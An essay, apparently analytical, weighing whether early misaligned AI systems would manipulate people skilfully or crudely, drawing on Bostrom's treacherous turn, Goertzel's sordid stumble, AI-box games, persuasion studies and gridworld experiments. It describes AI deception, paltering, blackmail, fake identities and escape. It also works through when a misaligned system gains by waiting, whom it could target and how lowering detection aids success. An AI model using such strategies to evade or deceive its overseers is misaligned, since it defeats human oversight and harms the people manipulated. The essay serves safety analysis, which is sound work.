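# Whether early misaligned AI systems would manipulate people skilfully or crudely

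## What the question is and what would count as skilled or crude

The companies that build AI systems have only indirect control over how a system will behave, and training sometimes produces one that pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Much of the worry about misalignment concerns systems powerful enough to overrule people. The first ones able to act against their overseers' wishes would presumably be weaker, and people who noticed in time could still cut off their access, retrain them or switch them off. An early misaligned system, in this sense, needs people's help, or at least their inattention, and has to get either one largely by communicating with them. Informed people disagree about whether it would do that skilfully or crudely.

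In an invented example of skilled manipulation, an AI system runs a company's servers and, for some purpose of its own, needs the password to a restricted machine. It spends a week helping an overworked engineer with real problems. It mentions, accurately, that two of them would have been quicker to fix from the restricted machine, and says no more about it. During an outage on Friday evening, the engineer offers the password without being asked. In a crude version, a system with the same purpose writes to the same engineer that the head of security has approved its access. She checks with the head of security, who sits at the next desk, and within four minutes the system is offline and three people are reading its logs.

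Both systems have the same aim and are equally ready to act on it, and they differ only in social skill. The patient one resembles the treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an AI cooperates while weak and acts on its own aims once it is strong. The clumsy one resembles the sordid stumble, in which an AI reveals its bad aims before it can deceive people about them. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* entry compares the two scenarios.

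### How a language model is made and becomes an agent

Nearly all the systems at issue are built around a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad stages of training. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the prediction would have been slightly better, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, including a physics textbook or a swindler's letter.

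Post-training then narrows this down, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards wanted outputs and penalises others. Some rewards come from people who rate or compare the model's answers. Since this rewards whatever the raters approve of, a familiar by-product is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Other rewards come from tasks that a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests. The model has no listener to please in these tasks, but it is rewarded for anything that passes the check, including shortcuts nobody intended. Many models also learn to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer or an action. Overseers can often check this text for signs of trouble, as well as the model's conduct.

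An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps without a human directing each one. Developers build agents by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and feeds back the result of each action so that the model can plan the next. This makes a large difference to manipulation, because a chatbot can manipulate only the person who opened the conversation, while an agent can look people up, write to them uninvited and contact them again later. The same report raises the possibility of agents that order gifts for their targets or blackmail them.

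Developers can't write an aim directly into the model through this process, and misalignment can arise in at least two ways. The reward may poorly represent what the developer wanted, or the model may learn the wrong aim from a good reward. In one experiment the report cites, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

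A misaligned system's aim can also be innocent. If an agent is told to get a bug fixed and lies to a reviewer so that the fix goes through, it is pursuing its user's aim by misaligned means. By contrast, a model that writes phishing emails on a fraudster's orders is doing what its user wants, so the case shows what such systems can do but not much about what they would do unasked.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and scheming

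Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief serves an end. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, treats deception as a kind of manipulation and manipulation as a kind of persuasion, but doesn't resolve the disputes over what these words mean. Manipulation need not involve deception, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Irving gets Tonya to do what he wants by nagging her, threatening to sulk, or making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his.

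Social engineering, a term from computer security, means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or approval they should withhold. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists definitions based on trickery, such as winning someone's trust to obtain unauthorised access. Pressure belongs in the definition too, because a stranger can also get an engineer to approve a change by wearing her down.

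Suppose the agent truthfully tells the engineer that without access tonight a hospital's booking system will be down by morning and patients will miss their treatment, and she is close to tears. This resembles one of Irving's tactics, which is to fix Tonya's attention on something she fears and heighten the fear, but it counts as honest persuasion under the definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation there as circumventing someone's capacity to reason, and borrow from the philosopher Noggle the idea that it leaves the target in a "faulty mental state". Fear in proportion to a real danger is not faulty. The appeal stops being honest persuasion if the agent inflates the danger, and arguably also if it holds the news back until she is too tired to think. In practice, few conversations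 are purely honest persuasion or purely manipulation, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach* acknowledges.

Suppose instead that the head of security objected to the agent's access request when it was discussed, and the agent writes only that he took part in the discussion. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and treats it as a form of deception distinct from stating falsehoods and from leaving things out. A monitor that checked only whether the agent's sentences were true would miss it.

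The agent might instead report that the approval has arrived because it misread a log. The engineer now has a false belief, but this is an error, because the agent did not produce the belief to serve an end. Language models make many such errors, and their confident false statements are usually called hallucinations. Error and deception are hard to tell apart from outside. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports broad agreement that deception requires an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, and *Lies, Damned Lies* notes that notions like belief and intention fit AI systems awkwardly. The same review reserves the term "strategic deception" for deception that is sensitive to incentives, which suggests a test based on when false reports occur. Error is the better explanation if false reports of approval are just as common when access would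 be useless to the agent, but it is hard to defend if they appear only when the agent needs access.

Scheming is narrower than any of this. It means knowingly hiding one's aims from overseers in order to pursue them later. Definitions vary, which affects what people count as an incident. In the annotation guide to *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of agents, scheming requires both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberate concealment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a survey of real-world incidents, defines it as covert misalignment of any kind, which includes coding agents that bypassed a safeguard against deleting files. Those agents would not meet the *SchemeArena* standard unless the deletions were part of a longer plan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects to calling a model a schemer when it has merely followed instructions. The narrow sense is the useful one here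 because it allows that a system can manipulate people without scheming, for example by lying on the spot to finish a job with no plan beyond it.

### Trying, succeeding and getting away with it

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both and warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* grants that capability is risky even without propensity, but calls this a risk of a different order, since people can tell a compliant model what to do.

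The DeepMind experiment shows that the number of manipulative attempts an AI makes can be a poor guide to their effect. In it, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India did exercises on public policy, finance or health. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning them over to a policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group. With another, they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive. A third group read information cards instead. In the policy conversations, a second language model, acting as judge, found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Yet on policy questions the two AI groups did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or agreed to sign a petition, though both AI groups had more such people than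 the group that read the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, but Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory. The 8.8% figure is also not quite a measure of what the model does unasked, because the experimenters supplied the goal, whereas a misaligned system would have its own.

Skill at moving a target is also separate from skill at escaping notice. The person who notices may be the target, but it may equally be a colleague, an auditor or an automated monitor reading the logs. With the engineer and the password, the combinations look like this:

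| | The engineer gives access | The engineer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | The system has what it needs and can go on | She thinks nothing of it, and the system can try someone else |
| Somebody notices | An auditor finds the conversation, perhaps too late | She reports it, and the system loses its access |

Much of the danger may lie in the mixed cells, so treating only the top left as skilled and everything else as crude could obscure it. A system that persuades only one engineer in fifty is a poor persuader, but it can keep trying without being noticed if its forty-nine failures look like ordinary requests. A system that persuades its target but leaves a plain trail can still do harm if the damage takes minutes and the audit happens monthly. An early misaligned system, by definition, cannot prevail once its overseers notice it, so escaping notice usually matters more than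 being persuasive. A system that is brilliant in conversation would therefore still be crude in an important respect if it left traces that got it caught.

### Five abilities

"Social skill" is too broad a term to settle this question, because it covers at least five abilities worth distinguishing, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

1. Arguing in one conversation: finding the facts, reasons and wording that move whoever is on the other side.
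2. Reading a particular person: working out what this engineer believes, wants and fears, and what she will find suspicious.
3. Keeping a false identity consistent over time: remembering what an invented colleague said last week, to whom, and what such a person would plausibly know.
4. Avoiding notice: keeping both the conversation and its traces from alarming the target or anyone else.
5. Judging when to act: recognising when an attempt would pay off, when it would only give the system away, and when the whole situation is a test.

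Four of these have rough counterparts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose list of capabilities relevant to losing control of AI includes persuasion, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), oversight evasion and situational awareness (what a system can work out about itself and its circumstances). According to the report, models now regularly show one part of situational awareness, called evaluation awareness, which means recognising that they are probably being tested. Keeping up a false identity for weeks is not listed separately, but it draws on deception, which is listed, and on the memory and planning that any long task needs. Evidence from before December 2025 showed that agents still lost track of their progress on long tasks. That finding will have become outdated quickly, since the report also estimates that the length of task agents can manage doubles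 about every seven months.

The patient system in the invented scene hardly argued. It understood the engineer and timed its approach well. The clumsy system wrote a good sentence but failed because the person at the next desk could refute its claim. The two systems might have scored the same on a test of persuasive writing.

### What depends on the answer

Crude first attempts at manipulation would serve as warnings, because developers would see a misaligned system fail while it was still weak and could look for what had gone wrong in its training. If the first attempts were skilled, the earliest visible sign might be the damage. Experts disagree about whether overseers would get such warnings. Some of those who think catastrophe implausible expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that when models misbehaved in laboratory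 settings, they typically failed in basic ways or got caught. This is fairly good evidence for crudeness, because experimenters can read everything a model writes. Incidents outside the laboratory are weaker evidence, because we know only about the ones that somebody noticed.

The answer also affects which defences deserve the most effort. Monitors, readable logs and a habit of reporting odd requests are a good defence against crude attempts. If the system is a skilled persuader, it is safer to assume that somebody will agree to its request, and to limit what one person's approval allows by requiring a second approver or narrowing the agent's permissions. The choice of defence also depends on which skills the system has. One that argues well but cannot sustain a false identity should be easy to expose with a phone call to the supposed colleague, whereas one that is good at timing might behave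 well throughout its tests and make the results misleading.

Warnings are useful only if people respond to the cause. The report describes early attempts to train models not to evade oversight. The training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, and in some cases the trained models produced outputs that the monitor missed. A developer who penalised every clumsy lie could therefore end up with a system that has the same aim but lies more skilfully.

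## The argument that it would be a skilled manipulator

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) criticises an obvious safety plan in which developers keep a new AI in a closed test environment, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it is friendly and cooperative. He objects that an unfriendly AI would also behave well in the test if it were clever enough to see that this would get it released. It would show its aims only once it was too strong for anyone to stop, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

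He tells a story about how sensible people could make this mistake. Driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents at first, then become safer as they get smarter. After years of this, developers have accurate data showing that smarter AI is safer, but the data come from systems that could not have pretended to be safe. The developers then test a far more capable system. Its behaviour inspires more confidence as it gets smarter, so they let it out.

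Besides behaving well, an AI keeping up a pretence might report less progress than it has made, fail hard tests on purpose, or adjust its thinking if it suspects that programmers are inspecting it. It might even malfunction in a way that teaches the engineers something and accept being shut down, so that they put more trust in a successor with similar aims. In another of Bostrom's versions, the AI doesn't pretend for most of the story. Its aim is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can only do this by giving good answers and earning money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its good record until then is genuine, but the sponsor can't use it to predict what the AI will do next.

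The social part of the argument comes from the same book's list of six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation includes psychological modelling and rhetoric. An AI could use it to recruit human supporters, to talk its gatekeepers into releasing it, or to persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

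In Bostrom's sequence, the AI first becomes better than people at designing AI, then rapidly improves itself and gains the other superpowers along the way. It begins to act covertly only after that, so it is already a highly skilled manipulator when it first needs to manipulate anyone. An early misaligned system has not gone through this self-improvement and has only the social skill its training happened to give it, so the argument must be revised before it applies to such a system.

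### The argument in four premises

For an early misaligned system, the argument could run as follows:

1. The system gains by hiding its aims while it is weak.
2. It can model its overseers well enough to know what would alarm them and what would win them over.
3. When it makes its first serious attempt, its manipulation is good enough to work.
4. It can tell when it is ready.

If all four premises hold, nobody sees a clumsy attempt, because the system doesn't try to manipulate anyone until it can succeed. The fourth premise matters more than it might seem, since a system that knew it was a poor manipulator would wait.

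LessWrong's entry on the treacherous turn gives two reasons for the first premise, that a misaligned AI would hide its aims. A weak agent gets more by cooperating and trading than by taking things by force, and its operators have less cause to shut it down or change its aims if it seems friendly. Both reasons assume that the agent has an aim it can better achieve by waiting. An agent that lies to a reviewer to get today's bug fixed gains nothing from being trustworthy until next year. Systems with long-term aims would still have a reason to hide them, but the first incidents might well come from systems with short-term ones.

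The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different doubt in 2016, arguing that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. Against this, the entry suggests that many tasks reward being more capable in general, while few reward having exactly the goals of a human. It is also doubtful that hiding an aim requires a web of lies, because a system that does its job properly until it stops doing so has very little to keep consistent.

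**Modelling its overseers.** Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, fear and suspect. But being able to predict what people in general would say is different from knowing what will persuade a particular engineer, and little of that writing records what happened when an AI tried to manipulate someone. Overseers can also control what the system sees, and plant false opportunities to find out how it responds. The best reply is that an assistant gets to know its users through its ordinary work. It reads their messages, sees which suggestions they accept, and learns who checks its work, all without doing anything suspicious. This helps much less with the people who read the logs, whom it may never interact with.

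Con artists learn partly from the people who see through them. A system that must avoid being caught has to succeed at its first serious attempt, so it can't learn that way, and general intelligence may be a poor substitute. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He responds to the suggestion that a superintelligence would be to us as a man is to a mouse by asking what happens if it is instead as an elephant is to a mouse.

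One reply is that the first serious attempt might not take much skill. Bostrom retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI designs proteins, orders the DNA for them from laboratories by email, and pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the vials. Bostrom points out that the biochemistry takes superhuman ability, but finding a gullible internet user and getting them to follow simple instructions does not. A system could also practise persuasion openly, since plenty of legitimate work, such as sales and fundraising, consists of changing people's minds, though it would have fewer legitimate chances to practise getting a password from an engineer.

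A misaligned system's chance of manipulating people successfully depends on facts that it can't easily check without giving itself away, such as how often anybody reads the logs. Waiting until it is more certain is also risky, because developers retrain and replace their models. If the system gets only one attempt and would gain the same from succeeding now or later, it does better to wait only if its chance of succeeding later, multiplied by its chance of lasting until then with its aims intact, is greater than its chance of succeeding now. With a 10% chance now and a 50% chance next year, waiting is better only if it has more than a 20% chance of lasting the year. If it expects a model with other aims to replace it in six months, it does better to try at once. About nine in ten such attempts would fail, so even a system that calculated perfectly could look crude to overseers.

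Bostrom answers that an AI may not mind its own termination if it expects the next system to have similar aims. This is plausible if a developer trains successive models in much the same way, but less so if the bad aim was an accident of one training run.

Good behaviour in tests is some evidence that a system is well-intentioned, so the complaint that no amount of it could count against the argument is not quite right. Suppose developers give a new system an 80% chance of being well-intentioned, a 15% chance of being misaligned and crude enough to fail their tests, and a 5% chance of being misaligned and skilled enough to pass them. A clean record rules out the crude possibility and raises the chance of good intentions to 80/85, or about 94%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise it further, because a skilled system would pass those as well, so the developers would need other evidence,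 such as an understanding of the system's internal workings. Before the tests, a misaligned system was three times as likely to be crude as skilled, but any misaligned system that passes them is skilled. Users who meet only the released systems should therefore expect more skill from a misaligned one than the developers saw in the laboratory.

### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who proposed to confine a powerful AI to a sealed computer, with only a text channel to its makers, and who were sure that nothing it wrote could persuade them to release it. He offered to play the AI in a private chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper, and to pay if he failed to get out. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games,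 played after people had begun to offer stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller protocol, and says he had followed its rules for the AI player in both games. The person playing the AI may use any argument, honest or dishonest, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time and may not consult friends.

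Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that anyone who read the transcript would say it would never have worked on them. As long as people don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they can't reassure themselves this way. He has disclosed only that his method involved no clever trick and that he did it "the hard way".

If the reports are honest, a single release is enough to refute the claim that nobody who had firmly resolved to refuse could be talked round in such a game. The reports are very weak evidence of how often this would happen. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and even in a random sample, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders also cannot tell what sort of persuasion worked. A gatekeeper might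 have given in because an argument frightened him, or because he thought a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously.

A real gatekeeper would have more than $20 at stake and could fetch a colleague. A real AI could have months instead of hours, could offer real money, and might need only one of several gatekeepers to give way. A larger difference is that the gatekeeper in the game knows from the start that the other party wants to get out, whereas the engineer who offered her password during the Friday outage never knew she was a gatekeeper. The games therefore test how well a player can read and argue with one person who is already on guard, but not whether the player can hide a purpose, keep up a false identity or choose when to act.

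### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

Those who expect AI to become superhuman at persuasion, meaning substantially better than the best people, usually begin with people who gained extraordinary power largely through their influence on others. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, and there is no obvious reason why the most persuasive person so far should mark the limit. Unlike these men, an AI does not get tired or lose its temper, and it could remember everything a target had ever told it, hold a million conversations at once and reuse whatever worked. It could also adapt its style to each person. A salesman who charms one customer may repel the next, so a system that adapted to every customer would outsell a whole team of salesmen without being better than any of them at his own style.

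One commenter on the post adds that a system able to simulate its target accurately could try out arguments on the simulation first. Another doubts that persuasion depends mainly on arguments. Charles Manson held his followers through drugs and power games, and Daryl Davis, who got members to leave the Ku Klux Klan, seems to have relied on more than better reasoning. On this view, the same words have different effects coming from a large frightening man, a small child or an AI, so the skills of great persuaders might not work through text alone.

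*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts an argument between its author and a sceptical friend. The friend thinks of power as something like an efficient market, in which people adapt to new tricks and society pushes back, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly. The author concedes that adults already have convictions that are hard to displace, and that religions have therefore grown more through births and conquest than through winning converts. A commenter suggests that there may be less room to exceed human ability in persuasion than in mathematics, because evolution has been selecting people for persuasiveness for a very long time. Presumably it has also been selecting them for the ability to resist manipulation.

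Sceptics also expect developers to limit what their models say, especially about whether the models themselves are safe. Such limits are less reassuring for a misaligned model than for a well-behaved one, because the developer would be relying on training that has already failed in at least one respect.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in four experiments, which involved 6,923 people according to *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026). The objection that AI persuasion has made little visible progress therefore seems out of date, at least for persuasion within a conversation, although Bocconi University's account of research on model size suggests that far larger models might gain less than one percentage point in persuasive power.

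The disagreement is partly about what "persuasion" means. People who find superhuman persuasion absurd tend to picture a speech that would make them abandon their deepest convictions, while people who take it seriously often include blackmail, bribery and lies. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong post, points out that you don't have to convince people that an act is good to get them to do it. For example, an early misaligned system that wants a password would not need to change anyone's convictions to get it.

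### Why slightly better than human might be enough

The weaker claim in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is that an AI wouldn't have to be much better than human persuaders if it could choose whom to persuade. It could back many ambitious people and concentrate on those who succeeded, so it would depend less on luck in any one career. The paper cites people who have already wrecked their lives under the influence of chatbots, and predicts that more ordinary people will become susceptible as models improve. These cases are evidence that existing systems can have extreme effects on some people, but they don't show that an AI could steer such a person towards a particular task.

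The dictators are a weaker precedent than they look. According to the post, Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also spend years failing. But Lenin could fail, go into exile and come back with his aims intact, whereas an early misaligned system would probably be retrained or switched off if people noticed its failure.

The value of making many attempts therefore depends on how often they expose the system. Suppose each approach to a new person succeeds with probability *s*, exposes the system with probability *d*, and otherwise has no effect. If the system keeps trying until it succeeds or is exposed, its chance of succeeding first is *s*/(*s* + *d*). With invented figures of 2% of people complying and 5% raising the alarm, that chance is 2/7, or about 29%. Making the system more persuasive, so that 3% comply, raises the chance only to 38%. Reducing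 the share who raise the alarm to 1% instead raises it to 67%.

### Whom it would have to persuade, and of what

How much skill is enough also depends on who can give the system what it wants.

| What the system wants | Who could provide it | What they would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A physical errand, or a rented server | Almost anyone | The job is harmless, or worth the money |
| Access to a restricted machine | A handful of engineers | The request is routine |
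| To keep running after an alarming log entry | The overseers who have read it | The entry has an innocent explanation |
| Wide deployment with little supervision | The developer's leaders | The system is safe |

The argument that a system could target the most susceptible people is strong for the errand. If one person in a thousand would do it without asking questions, there are about a thousand such people among a million strangers. The argument is weaker when the system needs a password that only five engineers hold, because the expected number of such people among them is 0.005. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raises a related doubt, based on personal impressions, that the people who become attached to chatbots are seldom the engineers and security experts whose help would be most useful. The system could approach the engineers through someone easier to manipulate,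 but each extra person involved might mention it to a colleague.

Explaining away an alarming log entry is even harder, because the overseers are already suspicious, there may be several of them, and they can reread the evidence after the conversation ends. Of these tasks, this one is the most likely to require something like Bostrom's superpower.

The developer's leaders are few and well informed, but *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that they would be easier to win over than most people, because the job selects for those who expect AI to turn out well. They also have commercial reasons to believe that their system is safe. Months of good work and clean tests would probably do more to convince them than any argument from the system, so a treacherous turn would require the least eloquence with this group. Powerful people have always had advisers with agendas of their own, and governments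 have mostly survived this, partly because a minister can ask a second adviser. That safeguard is weaker if the second adviser is another copy of the same model.

One commenter asked what an AI that was brilliant at persuasion but still depended on human workers would do with its influence. Another replied that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the arrival of robots that could replace those workers, and then take over. The second commenter added that much the same would probably happen, apart from the takeover, if the problem really had been solved.

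## The argument that its first attempts would be crude

An AI could convince everyone that it was safe only if it had already learned to deceive people and nobody had noticed it learning. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. He considers a system that people teach human values while its intelligence rises from below the human level to about that level. They teach it consistently, through its own interactions with them, and it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as they ask. Goertzel thinks such a system would very probably actually hold human values, because they are easier to have than to fake.

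Human values are an intricate network of beliefs and judgements that depend on one another and on culture. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that an AI picked at random would be unlikely to share them, and Goertzel infers that anything pretending to share them would have to fake a large number of beliefs and judgements. Besides the difficulty of keeping so many lies consistent, he mentions that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also points to mirror neurons, through which the brain reuses its own machinery to simulate other people, which works best when both share the same values. He concedes that the thesis may hold for some designs more than others.

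Most of this supports the claim that a well-taught system would be good, not that a bad one would be clumsy. The comparison also looks less favourable to Goertzel when the system is a language model. A model that can predict what a decent person would say has already learned the hard part of faking human values, whether or not it is decent. The only other things it needs are a different aim and a way of telling when to follow it. Goertzel's condition about scarce computing power may have a modern counterpart in the chain of thought, because a model that has to reason in text about what an honest system would say prepares its pretence where overseers can read it. But a simple pretence may need no written reasoning.

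### The sordid stumble

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes Goertzel's argument that people would catch an AI's lies, which goes a step beyond the claim that lies are hard to keep up. The treacherous turn includes a period in which the AI is clever enough to pretend but not yet to take control. Goertzel disputes that the AI could get through this period, because people would still be cleverer than it and in charge of it, and would see through the pretence.

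Goertzel had not named his view, so Baum and colleagues called it the sordid stumble. They define it as the view that an AI without human-desirable values "will behave in a way that reveals its human-undesirable values" before it "gains the capability to deceive humans" about what it values. The AI doesn't have to attempt a lie and fail, just as a toddler can draw on the wall in front of her parents without trying to deceive them. As Baum and colleagues explain Goertzel's reasoning, the AI would probably do something people disliked before it had learned that they disliked it.

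The IEET essay describes a related argument by Richard Loosemore, who considers an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that an AI that ignored so much of what it knew about people's meaning would have made similar mistakes all along, such as writing a sonnet when told to put the red block on the green block. Its makers would have noticed the fault long before it was dangerous. This is persuasive about a system that generally misunderstands people, but much less so about one that understands them and has a different goal. The agent that had learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin passed every test until somebody moved the coin, even though it wasn't hiding anything.

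Michaël Trazzi and Stuart Armstrong describe, but go on to reject, the version of the argument in which the AI does lie. On this view, effective lying makes up a tiny part of all the ways a system could behave, and the AI's early lies are "laughably transparent". It would have to be very capable to lie well at all, and extraordinarily capable to do so the first time without giving itself away. So it either doesn't try, or tries and gets caught. Trazzi and Armstrong reply that a system rewarded for people's approval can learn to manipulate them without ever telling a first lie.

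An AI system's crude early lies would serve as a warning only if few possible lies are convincing, an inexperienced system fails to produce one of them, and overseers are looking for deception and recognise it when they see it.

### How narrow the target is

Goertzel's remark about webs of lies can be made a little more exact by counting the possible contradictions. If a system tells the engineer several lies, each has to be consistent with the others and with whatever she can check. Five lies make 10 pairs that could contradict each other, and 20 lies make 190. An agent that invents people, as one did in July 2026 to put pressure on software developers, has to keep many lies consistent, because each invented person needs a history and plausible opinions. This is a good reason to expect false identities to be clumsy, but it gives little reason to expect clumsiness from a system that only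 keeps quiet about its aims.

Even a fairly good liar will probably be caught if it lies often enough. Suppose that each lie has a 99% chance of going undetected and that failures are independent. After 300 lies, the chance of at least one failure is about 95%. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the system could tell 300 lies in an afternoon. Copies that can't confer may also contradict one another. One might tell an engineer that the head of security approved a request on Monday, while another tells her colleague that he approved it on Tuesday. The system can reduce these risks by lying rarely, but then it has to be good at choosing when to lie.

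### Whether a language model is a beginner

The clearest examples of beginners come from very simple agents. *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Trazzi, 2018) describes a toy version of the scenario, built from a video game and based on an idea of Armstrong's. The agent gets a reward for each heart it collects. It can earn hearts by bringing crystals to a shopkeeper, or kill him and use his heart machine. For the first 100 steps of each 200-step episode, its bow kills the shopkeeper only half the time, and a failed attempt loses the agent as much reward as ten hearts would bring. Then it receives a bow that always kills him. After about 2,000 episodes, the agent had learned to serve the shopkeeper until it received the better bow, then kill him immediately.

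This looks like a treacherous turn, but the agent learned to wait by trial and error, and the same attempts on a real overseer would have exposed it. One commenter on the post argued that the experiment showed what Goertzel predicted, since a properly treacherous agent would foresee the result of misbehaving before doing anything overt. Someone replied in agreement, adding that the agent would then have to learn about overseers from something other than experience, perhaps books or Wikipedia.

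In a later experiment, more capable learners did not develop a treacherous turn on their own. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that Trazzi's agent had memorised an exact sequence of moves and failed badly if it started from a different square. They shuffled the positions of the objects and used neural networks, which can cope with variety. Once these agents had learned to serve the shopkeeper, they stopped exploring and never discovered that killing him paid better. The researchers could produce treachery only by deliberately rewarding agents for killing him whenever they had the strong bow. When the bow arrived partway through an episode, these agents behaved until then and turned on him afterwards in 88% of episodes under one set-up and 75% under another.

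So agents that know nothing in advance either stumble repeatedly or never find the treacherous strategy. But Ashcraft and colleagues used toy agents that had no language, whereas a language model has the other source of knowledge described in the reply to Trazzi. It has read countless accounts of lies, alibis and cover-ups, and of how people saw through them, before post-training gives it anything much like an aim of its own. So it already has some skill at composing lies by the time it has a reason to tell one.

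An early misaligned AI may still be a beginner at avoiding detection. Nearly all the accounts of deception in its training data describe a human lying to another human. Developers can read a language model's reasoning as it is written, and can run the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed to see when the lie appears. No human liar faces that scrutiny, so those accounts are a poor guide to evading it. The premise that early systems would be beginners is therefore fairly strong when applied to avoiding detection, though weak when applied to the wording of a lie.

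### Whether anyone notices, and what they make of it

Baum and colleagues point out that whether an AI's lies succeed depends as much on how closely people look as on how well it lies. Even an unskilled liar can deceive people who aren't trying to catch it, and close scrutiny can expose a skilled one. Scrutiny is likely to vary, because a developer testing a new model wants to find problems, while a company that uses an agent to save its engineers' time has a reason not to make them check everything the agent tells them.

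A commenter on the post by Trazzi and Armstrong suggests making the test easier for overseers by putting the AI in a toy world with toy humans, whom it could manipulate only in ways the developers could detect. A system inclined to manipulate people would then reveal this unless it deliberately held back, which it could do if it recognised the test and had a reason to pass.

Seeing the lie may not be enough either. Suppose the engineer catches the agent falsely claiming that the head of security approved its access. She has probably seen dozens of hallucinations from the same model, so she would naturally file a bug report. The lie wouldn't meet the formal definition of a sordid stumble, because she would have learned nothing from it about what the system values. Her developer colleagues might then adjust the model until it stopped claiming approvals it didn't have. In a footnote, Trazzi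 and Armstrong say it would be disastrous to restart and tweak the AI at every alarm until the alarms stopped.

The argument seems weakest in assuming that people would recognise the first attempts as manipulation. A language model's first lies might well be bad enough for people to notice, but people could easily take them for innocent mistakes, which the same model also makes.

### Why a weak system might act anyway

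A system that knows it would lose may wait, so the sordid stumble depends on the system having a reason to act early. It may not know how bad its chances are, or it may expect a successor with other aims to replace it before its chances improve.

*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls misaligned AIs "early" if they have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Even with such a low chance, an AI may do better to act now than to wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt would succeed 2% of the time now and 30% of the time next year. If the AI's aims have only a 5% chance of surviving until then, in the AI itself or in a successor, waiting would succeed 1.5% of the time, so it acts now, although it will fail 98% of the time. If its aims have a 20% chance of surviving, waiting would succeed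 6% of the time, so it waits.

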